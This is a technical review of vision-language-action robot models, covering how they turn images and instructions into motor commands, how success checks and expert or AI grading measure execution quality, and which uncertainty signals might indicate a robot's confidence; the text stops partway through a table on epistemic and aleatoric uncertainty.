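# Confidence, execution quality and reliability in vision-language-action robots

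## How these robots act and how they are scored

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned model that turns camera images, a plain-language instruction and readings of the robot's joints into motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them controlled remotely by a person. The term VLA dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model that expressed robot movements as text tokens. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey 89 works in the field and find that most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, while a newer group has under one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. Roboticists call the trained model a policy, meaning the rule that determines the robot's next action from what it observes.

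Some of these robots now work outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA model. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results from tests on more than 200 tasks. The earlier baseline model scored 0% at both closing a toolbox lid and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while the new model scored 93% and 52%. The new model succeeded in 96% of attempts on a Mercedes-Benz production line, but a reader quoted in the article pointed out that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

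Long household jobs are much harder. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated contest of 100 chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. It placed ninth, with 27.3% full-task success. For some chores, the team replaced its VLA model with GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that worked through observation and motion tools, because Astra had done better on those chores in the team's own trials. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) likewise describes frontier language models as able to issue robot actions directly, with reliability that varies by task.

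### From an instruction to a movement

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns an instruction such as "pick up the can" into actions for a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The model receives one or more camera images, the instruction, and the robot's joint state. Separate encoders convert each of these into lists of numbers, and the model projects the lists into one shared space, where the word "can" lines up with the region of the image that shows the can. An action decoder then uses this combined representation to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In most VLA models, each action consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation (roll, pitch and yaw), and one for how far it opens.

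A low-level controller then translates the actions into motor commands and keeps them within the robot's limits on speed and joint range. The arm moves, the cameras supply new images, and the model computes another chunk. Early chunks bring the open gripper towards the can, a later one closes the gripper, and the last ones raise the arm. Because the model computes the pick-up one chunk at a time, any measure of its confidence can change from one chunk to the next.

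The number of actions in a chunk varies between models. In π0, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, a chunk holds up to 50 actions. Kadam and Parsa list its control rate as up to 50 actions a second, so a full chunk covers about one second of motion. Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. Chunking reduces the build-up of small errors that comes from predicting one step at a time, and it lets a slow model control a fast arm. But the robot then acts for a while on an old image. If the can slips halfway through a chunk, the robot carries out the remaining actions as planned unless the software replaces them.

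Chunking can also visibly affect the robot's motion. In the simplest setup, the robot stops at the end of each chunk and waits for the next one. An onlooker may well take this pause for hesitation, although computing time alone can cause it. If the software computes the next chunk while the current one runs, the pause disappears, but the arm may jerk when the new chunk follows a different plan. Real-Time Chunking, which works on existing models without retraining, fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and generates the rest to continue smoothly from them.

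### Tokens and flows

The decoder can produce actions in two main ways, and the choice determines which confidence signals are available. *S²-VLA* (2026) divides current designs into models that generate actions as a series of tokens, as a language model generates words, and models that pass a representation of the scene to a separate action module.

In the simplest token-based design, developers divide the range of each action dimension into bins and give each bin a token. Moving the gripper up by a certain amount is one token, and moving it up slightly more is another. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes how models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, use these tokens. For each dimension, the model computes a probability for every token in the action vocabulary, selects the most probable one and decodes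 it into a movement. With seven dimensions, each action comes with seven probabilities, one for each selected token, and they are available without adding anything to the model. The model might assign a probability of 0.97 to closing the gripper but only 0.40 to its preferred sideways movement, with most of the rest on a movement in the opposite direction.

Tokens that divide actions into coarse bins work poorly for fast, dexterous tasks, and generating them one at a time is slow. OpenVLA makes about six predictions a second. Compressed tokens, which encode a whole chunk of actions in fewer tokens, reduce these problems. Still, the leading systems have mostly moved to continuous actions, and Kadam and Parsa describe flow matching as the current default among them.

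Flow matching starts from random numbers and turns them into an action chunk. Larchenko and colleagues give the recipe in a form that is easy to follow. Let a be a chunk from a human demonstration, ε a chunk of random noise of the same size, and t a number between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the two into a noisy chunk

x = tε + (1 − t)a

and the network learns to output the difference ε − a, which is the direction from the demonstration to the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that output. When the robot is running there is no demonstration to consult. The software draws pure noise, which corresponds to t = 1, and moves it in small steps against the direction that the network predicts, until t reaches 0 and a usable chunk remains. In the BEHAVIOR entry a chunk has 30 actions of 21 numbers each, so the process refines 630 numbers together. Diffusion models,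 the older relatives of flow matching, also reach an action by removing noise over several steps.

Both methods work well when there is more than one good movement. If the arm can pass a bottle on the left or on the right, different starting noise can lead to either path, whereas a model that averaged the two would steer into the bottle. But neither method gives probabilities for the chunk it produces, so an engineer has to get a confidence signal another way, for example by drawing several chunks for the same image and measuring how much they disagree. Because these probabilities are missing, Zollo and Zemel restricted their study to token-based models and left a baseline for the others to future work. A smaller family of models computes continuous actions directly, without tokens or noise. These are the fastest, but they output only one chunk for a given input, so an engineer can't measure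 disagreement between samples either.

Some models combine the approaches. The BEHAVIOR entry learns to predict action tokens as an auxiliary training task, but its flow-matching module does not take those tokens as input, and the robot acts without them. Token probabilities would therefore describe a prediction that does not control the arm.

### Rollouts, success checks and success rates

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. An automatic rule called a success check marks the rollout as passed or failed, either during the run or at the end. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of rollouts.

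Much of this testing happens in simulation, where software can reset the scene and read the exact position of every object. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, and was tuned so that simulated results would track results on the real robots. In LIBERO, the test suite that VLA papers report most often, a simulated Franka arm carries out tasks that vary in layout, objects, goals and length.

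In SimplerEnv, Valle and colleagues counted an attempt to pick up an object as successful once the robot had held the right object at least 0.02 metres above its starting height for five frames in a row. For moving one object near another, the two had to end up within 0.05 metres of each other. Over 500 pick-up scenes, the model SpatialVLA succeeded 191 times (38.2%), π0 161 times (32.2%) and OpenVLA 32 times (6.4%).

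Success rates depend heavily on the scenes used for testing. Several recent models score between 97% and 99% on the LIBERO benchmark. But Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0, both above 90% on the standard version, fell to 0% when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A high success rate on a fixed set of scenes may therefore reflect memorised movements as much as skill.

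Even with perfectly chosen scenes, success checks would still not measure how well a robot carries out a task. For example, two robots might be told to pick up a can. One moves straight to it, closes the gripper and lifts. The other knocks over a bottle on the way, drops the can twice, and lifts it on the third try. Both cans rise more than two centimetres and stay there for five frames, so both rollouts pass and count equally towards the success rate. The second rollout would pass even if the bottle were glass and broke, or the can were open and spilled.

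Poorly executed passes are common enough to matter. Among the rollouts that passed, Valle and colleagues saw collisions, unstable paths, repeated drops and some successes that seemed lucky. The two-centimetre threshold for a pick-up is also low, and their lowest grade for a successful pick-up includes runs in which the robot lifts the object, drops it and never picks it up again. Across the three models and four tasks, they also found 79 passes that should not have counted, for instance because the object was already inside its target when the scene began. The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives an unfinished rollout partial credit equal to the fraction of its goal conditions that the robot met, which measures how much of the task the robot completed but not how it did so. To distinguish clean execution from clumsy execution, evaluators need either a richer set of measurements or a specialist who watches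 the video and grades the execution as high, medium or low.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" turns up throughout this literature with three different meanings, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

Zollo and Zemel define confidence as the policy's probability of succeeding in the current rollout, given what the robot has observed and the action it is about to take. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so a robot that reports 80% on many rollouts should succeed on 80% of them. The probabilities on action tokens are not themselves confidence in this sense. The model is trained to predict the next action, so a token probability reflects how likely the model rates one small movement compared with the alternatives. A robot could assign high probability to every movement while reaching for the wrong can. Zollo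 and Zemel treat the token probabilities as a stand-in for the probability of success and test how good a stand-in they are.

Confidence can also mean how assured a motion looks to an observer. In Valle and colleagues' grading guide, a robot gets the top mark only if it "picks the target object up confidently, without hesitation or dropping". This criterion describes the movement rather than any probability inside the model, and a smooth motion may come from a good controller as easily as from a model with low uncertainty. The same paper also uses "confidence" for what its uncertainty metrics measure.

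Evaluators use a third measure, the statistical confidence level, to express how strongly a set of trials supports a claim about a robot's success rate or reliability. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. SpatialVLA passed 191 of 500 scenes, which supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its success rate on scenes of that kind lies between about 34% and 43%. This is solid evidence of mediocre performance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, cites a claim of 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. It also cites a 99.4% success rate for a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours. Only the napkin figure comes with a number of attempts, which readers need to work out how far to trust it.

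An operator deciding whether to let a robot continue would most like to know its probability of success. A VLA model provides rawer signals, such as token probabilities, disagreement between sampled chunks, or the unsteadiness of the commands. One question is how closely these signals follow the grades that specialists give to the execution, and what it takes to turn them into probabilities that an operator can rely on. Industry has long decided whether to trust a machine by running it many times and recording how often it fails, how long it works between failures and how much harm a failure does. Those records predict future performance only while conditions stay close to those of the test. A learned policy's success rate can drop from above 90% to 0% when somebody moves an object slightly, so a second question is which of these engineering methods still work for robots that run on such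 policies.

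## What experts grade when a robot succeeds

Execution quality is how well a robot carries out a task, apart from whether it finishes. It covers drops, collisions, repeated attempts, hesitation and the state in which the robot leaves the object. Progress, speed and safety are easy to confuse with it. Progress is the share of the task completed. Speed often goes with quality, but a robot can also be slow and careful, or fast and reckless. Safety concerns harm to people and property across everything a robot might do, and one video gives little evidence of it. An arm that swings just past somebody's face can still earn full marks for execution quality. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) marks robots down for visible collisions but warns that its grades do not certify safety.

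In practice, execution quality means whatever somebody has written into the grading guide, and the guides differ.

### Grading 908 successes

Valle and colleagues tested three models, SpatialVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, in simulation. Each model attempted four tasks, with 500 scenes per task: picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one on top of another and putting one inside another. The 6,000 attempts produced 908 successes, excluding false passes. Two engineers watched a video of each success, shown with the robot's instruction, and graded it high, medium or low. One had two years of experience after a master's degree in robotics, and the other had thirteen years after a master's in embedded systems. They graded the videos over 15 days, with at most 160 per session, and a third specialist settled disagreements.

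The team wrote separate criteria for each task beforehand. In "move near", for example, a high grade requires a direct approach, a grasp at the first attempt, no drops or collisions, and an object that keeps its orientation. A medium run may include one collision, one drop and a second attempt at the grasp. Repeated collisions, more than two drops or a changed orientation point to a low grade. This leaves some room for judgement, since exactly two drops are too many for medium but too few for low. In "put in", pauses to compute the next movement also count towards a low grade, so a slow computer could in principle lower a robot's grade.

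The table gives the number of high-quality runs out of all successes.

| Task | SpatialVLA | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 132 of 191 | 51 of 161 | 18 of 32 |
| Move near | 55 of 104 | 16 of 60 | 7 of 69 |
| Put in | 24 of 42 | 25 of 72 | 5 of 9 |
| Put on | 30 of 69 | 39 of 93 | 2 of 6 |
| All four tasks | 241 of 406 | 131 of 386 | 32 of 116 |

On "pick up", SpatialVLA and π0 had fairly similar numbers of successes, but SpatialVLA had 132 high-quality runs and π0 only 51. The engineers graded 84 of π0's successes as low quality. On "put in", π0 succeeded 72 times and SpatialVLA 42, but π0 had only 25 high-quality runs to SpatialVLA's 24. Over all four tasks, the two models had almost the same success rate (20% and 19%), but SpatialVLA had nearly twice as many high-quality runs.

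Grades do not always change the ranking. On "put on", π0 leads in both success rate and grades. OpenVLA's figures for the last two tasks rest on nine and six successes, which is too few to mean much. All three models failed most of the time, so the grades describe the occasional successes of fairly weak policies. Even so, 307 of the 908 successes, about a third, received a low grade.

### Turning events into a score

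An engineer can't tell from a single grade what went wrong. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) records individual events and computes a score from them. The collection holds 2,301 recordings of 15 kinds of real robot, drawn from 23 sources. The labels for each recording include whether the robot completed the task, which milestones it reached, each harmful event and its severity, and each retry. The labels for a failed run also show whether the robot could still have finished without help.

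Minor harm has no lasting effect, such as a bump or an object that lands intact within the robot's reach. Severe harm includes breakage, a large spill, contact with a person, or an object that ends up out of reach. A retry is a distinct new attempt at a step, so small corrections within one continuous movement do not count.

The score runs from 0 to 5:

score = B − H − R − U

B is 5 if the robot completed the task and 4p otherwise, where p is the fraction of milestones that the robot reached. H is 0 for no harm, 0.5 if the worst event was minor and 2 if it was severe. R is 0 for no retries, 0.5 for one or two, and 1 for three or more. U is 1 if the robot failed and could not have recovered alone, and 0 otherwise. Any run that completes the task or makes some progress gets at least 1.

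Suppose a robot has to place three rings. It drops the third on the table, picks it up and places it. The drop is a minor harm and the new grasp is one retry, so the score is 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. If the robot leaves the ring on the table, it has completed three pick-ups and two placements, or five of six milestones. Its score is then 4 × 5/6 − 0.5, or about 2.83. If the ring falls off the table and out of reach, the result is 3.33 − 2 − 1 = 0.33, which is raised to the minimum score of 1.

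Under this formula, a success can score anywhere from 2 to 5. Because only the worst harm counts, a robot that bumps into six things scores the same as a robot that bumps into one. A clean failure can also score the same as a destructive success. A robot that neatly puts a remote control in a drawer but doesn't close the drawer scores 3, as does one that finishes its task at the first attempt but breaks something on the way. Many owners would agree that these two results are equal, or even prefer the one with the open drawer.

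In the collection, 38.9% of successes involved harm, a retry or both. The researchers chose the recordings, which include several datasets built around failures and anomalies, so this figure is not an estimate for robots in use. It does show that flawed successes are common in recordings of real robots as well as in simulation.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol drafted most of these labels from the videos and requested extra frames in 59.8% of episodes. Human reviewers then checked 756 episodes that showed signs of a problem, such as a conflict with the original dataset's label, and a random 400 of the rest. They left 90% of the random sample unchanged. If the same rate holds for the 1,145 unchecked episodes, more than a hundred have at least one label that a reviewer would change. The reviewers could also see the draft labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with them.

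The weights are a matter of judgement too. Navasardyan and colleagues adjusted theirs until people who looked at a sample of runs were satisfied with the scores. Liu and colleagues used a more formal method. Ten specialists graded each of more than 6,000 real-robot runs from 1 to 10 on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. Specialists also ranked small batches of runs from best to worst. The researchers then wrote a formula based on measurable versions of the same four criteria and used a search algorithm to find the weights that brought its rankings closest to the specialists'.

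On runs not used for tuning, the tuned formula had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average expert grade, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.78 with weights the researchers picked by hand and 0.53 for success or failure alone. So the measurements capture most of what the experts respond to, but engineers can't reliably guess how much each measurement matters to the experts.

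### How well scores match people among successes

To check their score, Navasardyan and colleagues showed two reviewers 200 pairs of runs, each pair from the same task and set-up. The reviewers had played no part in setting the weights and saw only the instructions and videos. The score agreed with the reviewers' preferences 80% of the time on average, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time. Some mismatches arose because a reviewer overlooked a brief retry or bump, and others because reviewers preferred faster runs, which the score does not reward.

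These figures mix easy comparisons with hard ones. Almost everybody prefers a success to a failure, so any score that includes completion will agree with people fairly often. In a separate test, one reviewer ranked 10 to 15 runs on each of three tasks. The score's correlation with this ranking was 0.86 over all runs but only 0.50 among the successes, so most of the 0.86 comes from placing successes above failures, which a success check already does. Among the successes, a plain count of retries had a correlation of 0.78, and harm severity alone had 0.27. With one reviewer and three tasks, these numbers are rough, and they don't justify dropping the harm penalty.

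The same caution applies to the 0.90 in *Eval-Actions*. In the graded set, 37.4% of runs were failures, and the experts knew the outcome before they graded the runs. Valle and colleagues graded only successes, which makes their task harder and their grades more useful for this question. A confidence signal that separates high from low grades there must reflect something about the execution, since success can't explain the difference.

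### Measures that need no grader

In a simulator, software can measure much of the execution directly. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) recorded path length, time taken, collisions, slips and how well the arms moved together in eight tasks that need two arms, such as lifting a tray and packing a box. It also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a motion is shaky. The policy with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. In the box-packing task, π0.5 (a successor to π0) succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT, a smaller policy trained on one task at a time, in 48%. But ACT's jerk was a quarter of π0.5's, and its path was less than half as long.

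Yet Wang and colleagues found that the success rate separated the policies best. They measured separation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across policies divided by their mean. It was at least 1.0 for success in every condition, higher than for any other measure. This is a reason not to replace success rates with subtler measures.

But the result depends partly on how weak the policies were. In box packing, the six success rates were 54%, 48%, 12%, 4%, 2% and 0%, with a mean of only 20%, and dividing by a small mean gives a large coefficient. If six policies scored between 97% and 99%, as several do on the LIBERO benchmark, the coefficient would be about 0.01. Success rate distinguishes policies best while most of them fail, and measures of quality become more useful as policies improve and their success rates converge.

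Smoothness can also be misleading. The learned policies had lower jerk than human operators in 26 of 48 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to learned policies smoothing their output, while people who control a robot remotely make many small corrections. Moving slowly can also lower jerk, and even the fastest policies took three to ten times as long as people.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, work from video instead, so their method also applies to robots outside a simulator. They use a process reward model, a learned model that estimates how far along a task is, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Plotted over a run, these estimates form a curve, and the measures describe its shape. One measure of efficiency is

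efficiency = P_end × (P_end − P_start) / (sum of all changes in P, up or down)

where P is the estimated progress. The result is 0 if the robot ends no further along than it began, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. If progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, the efficiency is 1. If it rises to 0.6, falls to 0.2 when the robot drops the object and then climbs to 1, the changes add up to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the efficiency is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Further measures capture how far and for how long a run stays below its best point so far, and what share of the time it makes almost no progress.

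When only successes are graded, these measures can favor a less reliable policy. In a simulated task in which one arm hands a microphone to the other, Diffusion Policy had the cleanest successes, with an average efficiency of 0.95 against 0.88 for π0, but it succeeded in 44% of attempts and π0 in 98%. Ji and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy does well only while everything goes to plan and seldom recovers from a mistake. Its messy runs fail and so are not graded, while π0 completes some of its messy runs, which lowers its average.

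The same effect could distort expert grades. If a robot gave up whenever something went wrong, a large share of its successes would be high-quality. Measuring high-quality runs as a share of all attempts avoids this problem. In Valle and colleagues' data, SpatialVLA picked up the object well in 26% of all attempts and π0 in 10%.

### Hard cases

The same run can earn different grades under different methods. In one example, a robot smoothly moves a bottle near a can but leaves the bottle lying on its side. Valle and colleagues treat this as low quality because an open bottle could spill. Their motion measures largely missed the problem, since the arm's path was fine. Their criteria for "pick up" include no similar rule, so a robot can lift an object at an odd angle and still earn a high grade. Under the rules of *RoboGrade*, a bottle that topples without spilling is a minor harm, and the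 run scores 4.5. If the bottle empties over the table, the harm is severe and the score is 3. The stricter grade relies on a guess about what the bottle might contain. The milder score depends on whether anything spills, which is fair to the robot but of little use to someone who wants a warning before it handles a full bottle.

Lucky successes are harder to grade. Suppose the gripper misses a can, but the arm happens to push it to within five centimetres of its target. The criteria for "move near" don't count this as a good run, because a good run requires a proper grasp. But suppose the gripper closes on the very edge of the can, the can doesn't slip, and the rest of the run is perfect. This looks like skill on video, but whether it was luck depends on what would have happened with the can a few millimetres to the left, which no grader can see. The only way to find out is to repeat the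 attempt many times with small variations. Luck is therefore a property of the policy over many runs, and a grade for one run is at best weak evidence of it.

The grade for a slow but clean run depends on the scheme. The high grade used by Valle and colleagues rules out hesitation but sets no time limit, so a robot that moves slowly without hesitating can still earn it. *RoboGrade* does not include speed, so the run scores 5. The run loses marks in *Eval-Actions*, where one of the four criteria is completion time, adjusted for the task and the starting distance. Its efficiency is perfect under the progress measures of Ji and colleagues, because the progress curve never falls. But if the robot is so slow that its progress from one moment to the next drops below the threshold, the software counts the time as stagnation.

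Anyone testing a confidence signal against grades therefore needs to know which of these conventions the graders followed. A signal that rises when a robot slows down to be careful would look informative under one convention and useless under another.

### What disagreement between graders means

Valle and colleagues report 85% agreement between their two engineers, but this is not the share of videos on which they chose the same grade. It is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

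κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both engineers used the three grades in roughly the final proportions (44% high, 22% medium, 34% low), they would agree on about 36% of videos by chance. A kappa of 0.85 then means they gave the same grade to about 90% of the videos and disagreed on nearly 90 of the 908. That is very good agreement for a judgement of this kind. But standard kappa gives a disagreement between high and low the same weight as one between high and medium, even though the two would have very different consequences for anyone relying on the grades.

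The ten specialists in *Eval-Actions* were consistent too. On average, a specialist's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the consensus of the other nine. The reliability of a single specialist's grade was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging all ten raised it to 0.99. A team can therefore remove most of the noise from individual opinion by averaging grades from more people.

High agreement shows that graders apply the same criteria in the same way, but the criteria may still be wrong. Graders with a written guide and worked examples will tend to agree even if the guide leaves out something that matters, such as the contents of the bottle. Navasardyan and colleagues' two reviewers, who had no access to the event labels or scores, disagreed on 12% of pairs. More attention would settle some of those cases, but not a disagreement between someone who values speed and someone who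 values a gentle touch.

Evaluators can disagree even about whether a robot succeeded. In the RoboGrade collection, one source filed failures together with runs in which the robot recovered from an error. In another source, RoboArena, evaluators could count a lift as a success after the robot had dropped the object. The draft and final labels agreed on task completion in only 73.2% of the episodes that Navasardyan and colleagues flagged for checking.

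Disagreement between graders also limits what a confidence signal can achieve. If two careful graders put one video in ten into different classes, a signal that seemed to predict one grader's choices perfectly would have to be predicting that grader's habits as well as the robot's behaviour. The sensible response is to keep every grader's marks and report how often they differ, because settling a disputed run as "medium" by a casting vote hides the disagreement.

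### AI judges

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers would like AI models to do it. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven models on all 2,301 recordings. They excluded OpenAI's models because one of them had drafted the labels. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gave exactly the reference score for 58.0% of recordings and was off by about half a point on average. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, was 89.7% for whether the robot had completed the task but only 57.1% for the severity of harm and 58.4% for the number of retries. It recognised over 93% of the recordings without harm but only about a third of those with severe harm. Such an AI judge mostly detects what a success check already detects, and it often misses the events that make one success worse than another.

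Specialised training helps a model grade runs as experts do. Liu and colleagues trained a model with about four billion parameters on their experts' grades, and its scores on new runs had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' grades. A general model of similar size without this training had a correlation of about zero. The trained model's correlation fell to 0.71 when both the task and the robot arm were new to it.

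Ji and colleagues found a similar gap when they showed judges two moments from one run and asked whether the later one showed progress or a setback. When the moments differed least, a model trained on robot recordings was right 80% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% and GPT-5.2 47%. Guessing would give 50%. The two general-purpose models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

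Liu and colleagues also used their trained judge to compare five policies over 20 attempts at each of five tasks. RDT, a diffusion-based policy, succeeded in 56% of attempts and ACT in 40%, but RDT's average quality score was lower, at 2.4 out of 10 against ACT's 3.7. This resembles what Valle and colleagues found with human graders. But no expert graded these runs, and an error in the judge could favour one policy's style of movement.

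### Whose purposes a grade serves

The engineers who worked with Valle and colleagues looked for hesitation, drops and collisions to judge how competent the robots were. The RoboArena evaluators were comparing policies and cared less about such details. When they judged two successful runs equally good, the *RoboGrade* score also produced a tie in only 35% of cases, mostly because it deducted points for retries or minor harm that the evaluators had not penalized. A measure of progress alone matched 83% of these ties. But such flaws could still affect evaluators' judgments. When they preferred one of two successes with equal progress, adding the penalties raised agreement with their choices from 20% to 70%.

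The score also has some practical support as a way to select training data. Navasardyan and colleagues trained small policies in simulation on about 12,000 time steps of recorded runs. Policies trained on the highest-scoring runs succeeded in 95.9% of tests and caused harm in 31.9%, compared with 91.4% and 40.1% for policies trained on a random choice of successful runs. With four times as much data, the difference shrank to one percentage point in success and two in harm. A developer who wants a robot to learn how to recover might also prefer to keep some runs with drops and retries, which a strict score would remove.

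A retry may matter little in a factory as long as the part arrives on time, but with a wine glass in a kitchen it is another chance to break the glass. Navasardyan and colleagues accept that such settings may need their own weights and definitions of severity, and ask anyone who changes them to test the new version and report it separately from the standard score. Their score also doesn't account for whether the instruction itself is safe. A robot told to pour bleach into a drinking glass would score 5 if it did so on the first attempt without spilling any.

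## Where a robot's confidence signals come from

A VLA model has no output for confidence, so engineers compute a signal from something else it produces. Valle and colleagues adapted eight such signals for robots. Four use token probabilities, three measure how unsteady the robot's commands are, and one compares the model's answers across several runs on the same input. All eight are uncertainty metrics, so a higher number means less confidence. Newer methods, most of them from 2026, work on flow-matching models.

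### Token probabilities

When a token-based model chooses a token, each of four formulas can condense the candidates' probabilities into one number. In the table, p₁ is the largest probability, p₂ is the second largest, and the two right-hand columns show the results for invented cases with four possible tokens.

| Measure | Formula | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1 − p₁ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
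| Margin | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gini concentration | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.09 | 0.67 |

Both cases have the same top probability, but which one counts as more uncertain depends on the formula. The second is more uncertain by margin, because one rival comes close to the preferred token. The first is more uncertain by entropy and by Gini concentration (the chance that two tokens drawn at random from the distribution would differ), because the remaining probability is spread over three tokens instead of one. Raw entropies are also hard to compare between models, because the maximum grows with the number of tokens, from ln 4, or 1.39, for four tokens to about 10.4 for OpenVLA's vocabulary of 32,064.

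One action takes several tokens, seven in OpenVLA and thirteen in SpatialVLA, and Valle and colleagues average the uncertainty across them. This can hide a single uncertain token. If six tokens have a top probability of 0.97 and the token for sideways movement has 0.40, the average uncertainty is only 0.11, although the gripper may be about to miss the can. Averaging again over a whole run makes a brief rise in uncertainty even harder to detect.

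The formulas also don't depend on what the tokens mean. A model that splits its probability evenly between two neighbouring bins is choosing between nearly identical movements. If it splits the probability evenly between far left and far right instead, all four numbers are the same as before, even though the choice could determine whether the task succeeds.

π0 raises the same problem as the BEHAVIOR entry, whose tokens don't control the arm. Valle and colleagues took π0's probabilities from its language head, the part of the network that would normally produce text, while the arm follows a separate flow-matching module. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tried a similar signal on SmolVLA, a small flow-based model, and found almost no correlation between the entropy of its language tokens and its success across ten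 simulated tasks.

### Unsteady commands

The second group of metrics needs only the commands. Let aₜ be one dimension of the action at step t. The software computes

first difference: aₜ − aₜ₋₁

second difference: aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂

third difference: aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃

and averages the absolute values over all dimensions. Here are two invented sequences of commanded positions, in centimetres.

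| | Steady: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Wavering: 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First differences | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, −1, 2, −1 |
| Second differences | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 3, −3 |
| Third differences | 0, 0 | 6, −6 |
| Average sizes | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 3, 6 |

First differences are large whenever the arm moves fast, even in a straight line. Second differences remove constant speed, and third differences amplify both rapid back-and-forth changes and noise. Valle and colleagues had to use a window of eight steps because shorter windows gave unstable values.

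The meaning of the first difference depends on what an action encodes. If actions are displacements rather than positions, the first difference already measures a change in speed. The average also mixes centimetres, angles and the gripper's opening. If the gripper command jumps from 1 (open) to 0 (closed) while the other six numbers change by 0.01 each, the gripper accounts for 94% of the first-difference score, and a well-timed grasp looks like instability.

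Valle and colleagues reason that a model uncertain between two plans will send commands that alternate between them. This can make an arm jerk, but an arm can also jerk because two successive chunks don't join smoothly, because the people who recorded the demonstrations had shaky hands, or because the robot has to swerve around something. A model can also be badly wrong without any jerking. In many of OpenVLA's failures in the study, the robot hardly moved and its instability was close to zero. The team suggests a minimum-motion threshold, which would catch those cases but not a robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong object.

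The same study applies nearly identical formulas to the gripper's measured path and calls them quality metrics. Since the commands produce the path, it is hard to see why unsteadiness should count as uncertainty in the commands but as poor quality in the path. It is safer to treat unsteady commands as a possible symptom of uncertainty. This matters for any comparison with expert grades, because graders mark down jerky motion whatever its cause.

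### Repeated inference on the same input

Another approach is to give the model the same image and instruction N times and measure how much the resulting actions vary. For each dimension d, the software takes the standard deviation of the N values, then averages over the D dimensions:

execution variability = (1/D) Σ_d √( (1/N) Σₙ (aₙ,d − mean of a_d)² )

If four runs give sideways movements of −2, −2, 2 and 2 centimetres, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.

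Valle and colleagues used four runs, and the outputs were identical every time in six of their twelve combinations of model and task, including all four tasks with OpenVLA. A model that always selects the most probable token makes the same choice on every run, even if that token has a probability of 0.26 and the three others have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The lack of variation therefore results from the selection rule and does not show how confident the model is.

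The output of flow-matching models varies from run to run, but the variation may be harmless. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot must put two moka pots on a stove. The robot can start with either pot, so sampled action chunks head in different directions and their entropy is well above that of other tasks, even though each chunk may be a good plan.

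### Ignorance and variety

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety or noise in the data, such as demonstrators going around a bottle on either side, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce it. The difference matters to an operator because a robot with two good plans can carry on, while a robot in a situation its training did not cover may need help.

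Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two. Imagine many policies whose weights (the network's learned numbers) all fit the training data about equally well. For a given input,

total variance = average of the variances within each policy + variance of the policies' mean actions

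The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. In an example with two such policies, −2 is a move to the left and +2 is a move to the right.

| Situation | Policy A | Policy B | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance from sampling A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bottle | left or right, 50:50 | left or right, 50:50 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
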